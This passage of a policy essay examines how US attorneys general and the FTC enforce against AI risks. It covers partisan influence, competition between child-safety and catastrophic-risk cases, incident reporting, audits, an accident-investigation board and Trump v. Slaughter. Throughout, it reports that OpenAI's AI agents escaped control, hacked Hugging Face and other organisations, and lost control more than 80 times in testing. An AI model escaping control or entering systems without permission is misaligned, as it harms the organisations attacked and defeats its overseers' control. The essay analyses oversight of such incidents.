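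This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk, but it doesn't show how prosecutors spend their time. A survey respondent can rate both risks highly, but a lawyer who spends a week reading a teenager's chat logs can't spend that week on the records of a safety test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether one risk can displace another in funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

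Hoes and Gilardi tested how existential warnings affect concern about immediate harms. For American enforcement, where the larger number of cases concern children, it matters more whether stories about immediate harms make people care less about a catastrophe. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people read a few headlines, two years before an escaped AI system hacked a company. Months of news coverage might have a different effect.

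*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments to argue that people should generally assume it is false that one AI risk distracts from others. That is reasonable for public concern, but in an office with a fixed number of lawyers, cases must compete for staff to some extent. Whether attention to one risk reduces enforcement on others therefore depends on whether the office gets more lawyers.

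### What party control changes in older fields

Fields with a longer record of enforcement offer better evidence on whether officials act differently after a change of party. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. All seven responded to political pressure, and in five, including the FTC, output changed immediately after a new leader arrived. Appointments mattered more than budgets, new laws or signals from Congress.

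In *The determinants of federal and state enforcement of workplace safety regulations* (2014), Juergen Jung and Michael Makowsky examined 1.6 million inspections between 1990 and 2010. Fines were smaller under Republican presidents, both when inspectors first issued them and after companies had negotiated them down. The president's party mattered most for the largest negotiated reductions. State inspectors also found fewer violations when local unemployment rose.

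Robert Innes and Arnab Mitra's *Parties, Politics, and Regulation* (2015) compares congressional districts that a Republican narrowly won with those that a Republican narrowly lost. These districts should otherwise be similar, which helps separate the effect of a politician's party from the effect of the kind of place that elects that party. Polluting plants received fewer Clean Air Act inspections in the first year after a new Republican took office, even though members of Congress don't direct inspectors.

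These studies are most relevant to federal enforcement. If new leaders could redirect the FTC when presidents couldn't dismiss its commissioners at will, they can probably redirect it more easily now that presidents can. The findings on fines suggest that party influence may affect how much companies pay to settle more than it affects who gets sued.

These studies are a poorer guide to state AI cases. Inspectors visit thousands of workplaces and factories every year, so researchers can measure even a modest partisan difference, but nobody routinely inspects AI developers. The studies also measure the amount of enforcement, not which risk gets attention. In two of them, Republicans were more lenient with companies, whereas Republican attorneys general have filed most of the state suits against AI companies.

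Party seems to matter less to attorneys general when they take on companies than when they fight over federal policy. Weaver and colleagues report that in 2025, 38 attorneys general jointly proposed remedies in an antitrust case against Google, and 47 urged technology companies to limit deepfake pornography. That June, 22 Democrats and 26 Republicans filed opposing briefs over Trump's deployment of the National Guard to California. Republicans have also pursued technology companies on their own, and Texas's Ken Paxton obtained $1.375 billion from Google over privacy. These counts don't control for other factors, but they fit the mix of parties in the AI cases.

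### Two suits against OpenAI, 33 days apart

The October suits can usefully be compared with California's because both target OpenAI, rely mainly on state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and came within four months of the Hugging Face hack. The eight states that sued in October lead with harm to children and other users, while California leads with unsafe testing.

The law allowed officials to prioritize either risk. Of the ten counts in Florida's June suit, four allege deceptive or unfair practices and one alleges a public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida used nuisance law against ChatGPT's effects on its users, and five months later Bonta used it against the way OpenAI tests its models.

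Crowding out doesn't explain the difference well, because the October plaintiffs raised loss of control as well as child safety. Campbell's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (2026) describes their suits as covering everything from ChatGPT's design to rogue agents. Some of the demands would also restrict self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Partial crowding out is still possible, since lawyers may spend little time on a claim that appears in a complaint.

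Party affiliation doesn't explain it well either. Oregon's Dan Rayfield, a Democrat like Bonta, raised risks to children first, and Iowa's Republican attorney general had already demanded that OpenAI stop its tests.

OpenAI's own behaviour may explain more, since an attorney general has less reason to sue a company if he can get changes by talking to it. In September 2025, Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety and thought the company was acting urgently, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In 2026 he accused the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigation of the hack, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

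Bonta also had more leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed an agreement with his office to restructure as a for-profit company. Few other states could have expected its top executives to negotiate in the same way. The eight October states already had shared lawyers and a set of claims from the Meta litigation, which made it easier for them to start with child safety. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most, but none of them depends on one risk having displaced the other.

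### Is catastrophic risk neglected or overrated?

People who think catastrophic risk gets too much attention point to harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". They dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering and wanted action on actual risks. Britain's House of Lords has called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee named cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as more immediate dangers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

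Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful and moving the discussion away from people the products have already hurt. The companies do have something to gain from such talk, but that isn't evidence for or against the risk being real.

*Big bang, low bar* defends the main reply, which is that even an unlikely danger can deserve a great deal of attention if it is bad enough. That supports investigating catastrophic risk, but not any particular way of dividing an attorney general's staff between catastrophic and other risks.

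The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of attention. The 2023 critics were reacting to headlines, summits and speeches, where extinction had become a prominent subject. Catastrophic risk may have received more public discussion than the critics wanted, even though enforcers had barely touched it.

Enthusiasm for AI may also have drawn attention away from both kinds of risk. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from the AI committees of 18 states and found that they consistently emphasized benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely. These committees don't enforce laws, but legislators rely on them when deciding what to regulate. Where committees treat every risk lightly, taking risks in general more seriously would achieve more than moving attention from one risk to another.

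Campaigners worried about catastrophe have their own reason to talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement. They found more concern when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health, and tested their approach on 1,063 people. They work for campaigning organisations and published before the 2026 hacks, which may have made loss of control feel much less remote. But if they are right, an official who wants support for action on catastrophic risk might do better to start by talking about harms to children.

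The critics' case is now harder to make in one respect, because investigating OpenAI's escaped agents is enforcement over something that has already happened, and the organisations the agents attacked are present victims. The argument about neglect has also changed. Officials are now acting on loss of control but have shown much less interest in the risk that someone will use a model to build a biological weapon.

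Child safety could still take enforcement away from loss of control when the states settle. This will have happened if the settlements keep the terms on children and drop those on testing, because the settlement terms determine what the company has to change.

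## What could keep enforcement tied to the size of the risk?

If an attorney general settles with OpenAI and drops the demands about testing, no law requires the attorney general to explain why. Legislators could limit this discretion by making companies report dangerous incidents, having outsiders check companies' claims, or letting other people sue when an official won't. They could also protect officials from dismissal, although the Supreme Court has made that much harder at the federal level.

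### Incident reports with fixed triggers

A reporting duty requires a company to tell the state about an incident whether or not current officials want to hear about it. If an official ignores the report, it stays on record, where a successor could find it.

California's reporting duty depends mostly on deaths, injuries or huge losses, which is why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face hack. Legislators could instead base the duty on what the AI system did, such as entering another organisation's computers without permission. Engineers can often establish that long before anyone knows how much damage followed. American aircraft operators already work under similar rules, which require them to report an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls immediately, even if nobody is hurt.

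A broad reporting trigger would bring in many reports, including trivial ones. Someone would have to decide, for example, which of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control during testing deserved attention. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already vary their reporting deadlines by severity. This helps sort reports but still leaves officials some discretion.

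A report also does little good if nobody can find out what went wrong. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that California, New York and Illinois require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Investigators of an incident involving an AI agent would need the agent's activity logs, the system's documentation and information about the tools it used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). In the EU, companies that provide AI systems must investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that they report the results.

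### Outside verification

An independent audit makes it harder for an official to spare a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one without good reason, because the official has to explain why the decision contradicts the audit. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) gives the example of the June 2026 order that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. The public had to choose between evidence the government wouldn't disclose and a rebuttal from a company defending its own interests.

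The best evidence on audits comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Wilf-Townsend describes. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically under-reported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. When auditors were assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and monitored more closely, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Credit rating agencies, whose assessments contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, are the better-known failure. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor could likewise get a report that understates the risk.

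States have started to write audits into law, but not all of them require audits. Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Audits under California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, are voluntary. The state will approve auditors, and if someone sues a company over harm from AI, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors with standards of independence from 2029, but doesn't require developers to hire one.

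Even an honest auditor can see too little. OpenAI gave the researchers who examined the Hugging Face hack access to only 18 days of activity. Whoever licenses the auditors can also favour some over others. But Wilf-Townsend argues that politicians would interfere less often if licences ran for several years and the government had to follow a formal process to end one.

### The Carnegie report and California's next steps

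The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* on 10 November 2026. The paper, by lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. It builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach.

One paper recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also points to early choices that will shape California's law for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports.

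Clear rules on what the law covers and how officials sort reports would reduce their discretion the most. If the state publishes criteria for which reports are urgent, an office can't quietly set aside an urgent report about a company the governor likes. More detail in companies' safety frameworks would help too, because officials can check a specific promise, such as OpenAI's risk tiers, more easily than a vague one.

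More evaluators would give officials better evidence. Plans for self-improving AI could increase discretion in enforcement, depending on who decides when a system has become too dangerous. None of these steps would require officials to act, so Attorney General Rob Bonta could still decide not to bring a case.

The pool of independent experts is also small. Since finishing work on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't discredit their advice, but a state may struggle to find auditors with no ties to the companies.

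Eight days later, California officials recommended going further. They want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also want the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

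Standards and mandatory tests would limit officials' discretion, but the shutdown power would give them more, because a governor could use it against a disfavoured company much as federal officials may have used export controls against Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by defining in advance what counts as an emergency and giving the company a quick hearing before a judge. Newsom attacked Trump when he announced the plan, saying Trump "shrugs his shoulders" about AI. The recommendations may still be sound, but the attack gives Republicans a reason to see them as partisan.

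### An investigator that doesn't assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board separates finding the cause of an accident from punishing anyone for it. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. Because it has to investigate all of them, its members can't skip a crash that embarrasses an ally. The board can't fine an airline, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to lose by being candid.

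A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates the airlines. Without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

The board's work on the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows how much influence it has even though it cannot give orders. Its final report made 50 recommendations. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that their bill left out many of these, including a requirement for collision-warning technology. Lawmakers revised the bill with the board's help the following month, but in July the board's chair was still urging Congress to act (WTOP News, *After Reagan National midair collision probe, NTSB chair urges Congress to act*, 2026).

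To protect the National Transportation Safety Board from politics, Congress moved it out of the Transportation Department and allowed no party more than three of its five seats, as a group of senators reminded Trump in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025). Trump had just fired the board's Democratic vice chair, Alvin Brown. In March 2026 the White House also dismissed a Republican member, Todd Inman, alleging misconduct. Inman called his dismissal a "political hit job", and the board had more than 1,000 investigations open at the time (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*).

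An AI accident board would also depend on reporting triggers and preserved logs because, unlike a plane crash, an AI agent's escape inside a company can go unnoticed by anyone outside. Protecting companies' admissions could weaken enforcement, since Bonta and the states that sued in October all rely on what OpenAI has admitted. One compromise would be to keep the board's conclusions out of court but let attorneys general obtain the logs.

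### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of its history, the FTC was the standard American example of an independent regulator. A president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary under a new president. In March, Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

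The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal from the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove people who use executive power, and that the FTC uses it when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

The ruling probably bars an independent federal AI regulator with similar powers, such as the licensing body that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, but it may still allow a board that only investigates. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" and didn't decide how far a president controls officials who have only the latter. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that could also order AI companies to change their security practices. Such an agency could do more to prevent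 the next incident, but the president could probably fire its leaders.

The law still bars any party from holding more than three of the FTC's five seats, as the law firm Weil notes. But it doesn't require a president to fill the others, and Trump has left the commission with two Republicans. A one-party commission can still bring good cases, but it has no member from the other party to object when it drops one. Ferguson, now the chairman, used to object from the minority, and the public learned from his dissent over Snapchat's chatbot that commissioners disagreed about the case.

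The law firm Debevoise expects larger policy shifts from one president to the next (*Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority*, 2026). AI cases are especially exposed to these shifts because Congress has passed no detailed AI statute, so FTC commissioners must decide what counts as "unfair" or "deceptive". Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, expects the president's influence to show gradually, in which cases the commissioners choose and how they read the law (*The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). Branch thinks this could happen under either party. A conservative commission might decline to enforce, while a progressive one might override state laws it considers too weak.

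So far, presidential control hasn't stopped the FTC from looking into the risk of losing control of AI. The agency reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic a month after Trump's "hoax" post. That is an early step, and what the commissioners do with the answers will be better evidence.

The old protections never removed politics either. Decades before this ruling, Wood and Waterman found that the FTC's output changed as soon as a new leader arrived. In Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026), Neil Chilson, a Republican and former FTC technologist, says the commission's bipartisan tradition had already eroded under Biden. He expects more pressure on Congress to pass laws instead of leaving decisions to agencies. A law with a fixed fine for refusing a safety test would give commissioners less discretion than a ban on "unfair" practices. States can still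 protect their own regulators from dismissal, because the ruling rests on the president's powers under the federal constitution.

### Cases brought by both parties

Attorneys general from both parties can limit partisanship without any new law by suing together. A case that needs support from both parties has to leave out Republican complaints about "woke" chatbots and may have to leave out Democratic claims of algorithmic discrimination. Companies also find it harder to dismiss a bipartisan case as a political attack.

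Such coalitions are possible, but the record doesn't show that they choose better cases. Forty-two attorneys general are investigating OpenAI together, and 26 asked Congress in September for rules on how companies develop AI. But a coalition doesn't correct an agenda that both parties share, such as a preference for cases about children. It also can't make a reluctant attorney general act, because members join by choice.

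### Letting citizens sue

If private citizens can sue, an official can't block enforcement by doing nothing. Families have already sued over chatbots, and four non-profits have sued over catastrophic risk.

Legislators have mostly left the right to sue out of laws on advanced AI. San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53's supporters gave up liability provisions to get it passed. The EU's AI Act doesn't give citizens the right to sue either.

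Private suits work best after someone has been hurt, so they are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. Under the California law the non-profits are using, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, while the attorney general doesn't. Companies can also send customers to private arbitration or pay them to settle, and then the public may never see the evidence.

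Legislators could let people sue a company for breaching a duty, such as the duty to publish a safety report, without having to prove injury. A judge could then order the company to publish the report without estimating the chance of a disaster. But law firms might look for paperwork errors because those are the easiest to prove, and companies might spend more on documents than on safety.

### The case for political control

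A drawback of insulation is that voters can't remove an official who is protected from politicians. Roberts argued that when one elected person is responsible, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." In *The executive branch needs an executive*, Rogers (2026) makes the same point about commissioners, whom voters can't dismiss. Roberts added that independent agencies don't escape politics, since freedom from the president often makes them more dependent on Congress.

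The history of AI enforcement partly supports this argument. Elected attorneys general told OpenAI to stop its tests within weeks of the Hugging Face hack, and an elected senator opened the first committee inquiry. Politicians who want attention have a reason to take up a new danger before experts agree on it, while a protected regulator could safely wait.

However, elections are an imprecise way to control AI enforcement. People vote for a president on many issues at once, and Trump can't run again, so voters who dislike how his FTC handles AI can punish only his party. Political interest also tends to come after visible harm, and with biological weapons the first visible harm could be a catastrophe.

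Reporting duties and audits are easier to reconcile with democratic control than protection from dismissal is. Elected legislators would write the requirements, and elected officials would still decide whether to sue. Voters could judge that decision better if the state published enough of what it learned. California's summaries of incident reports will be anonymised, so voters won't be able to tell from them which company the attorney general has chosen not to act against.
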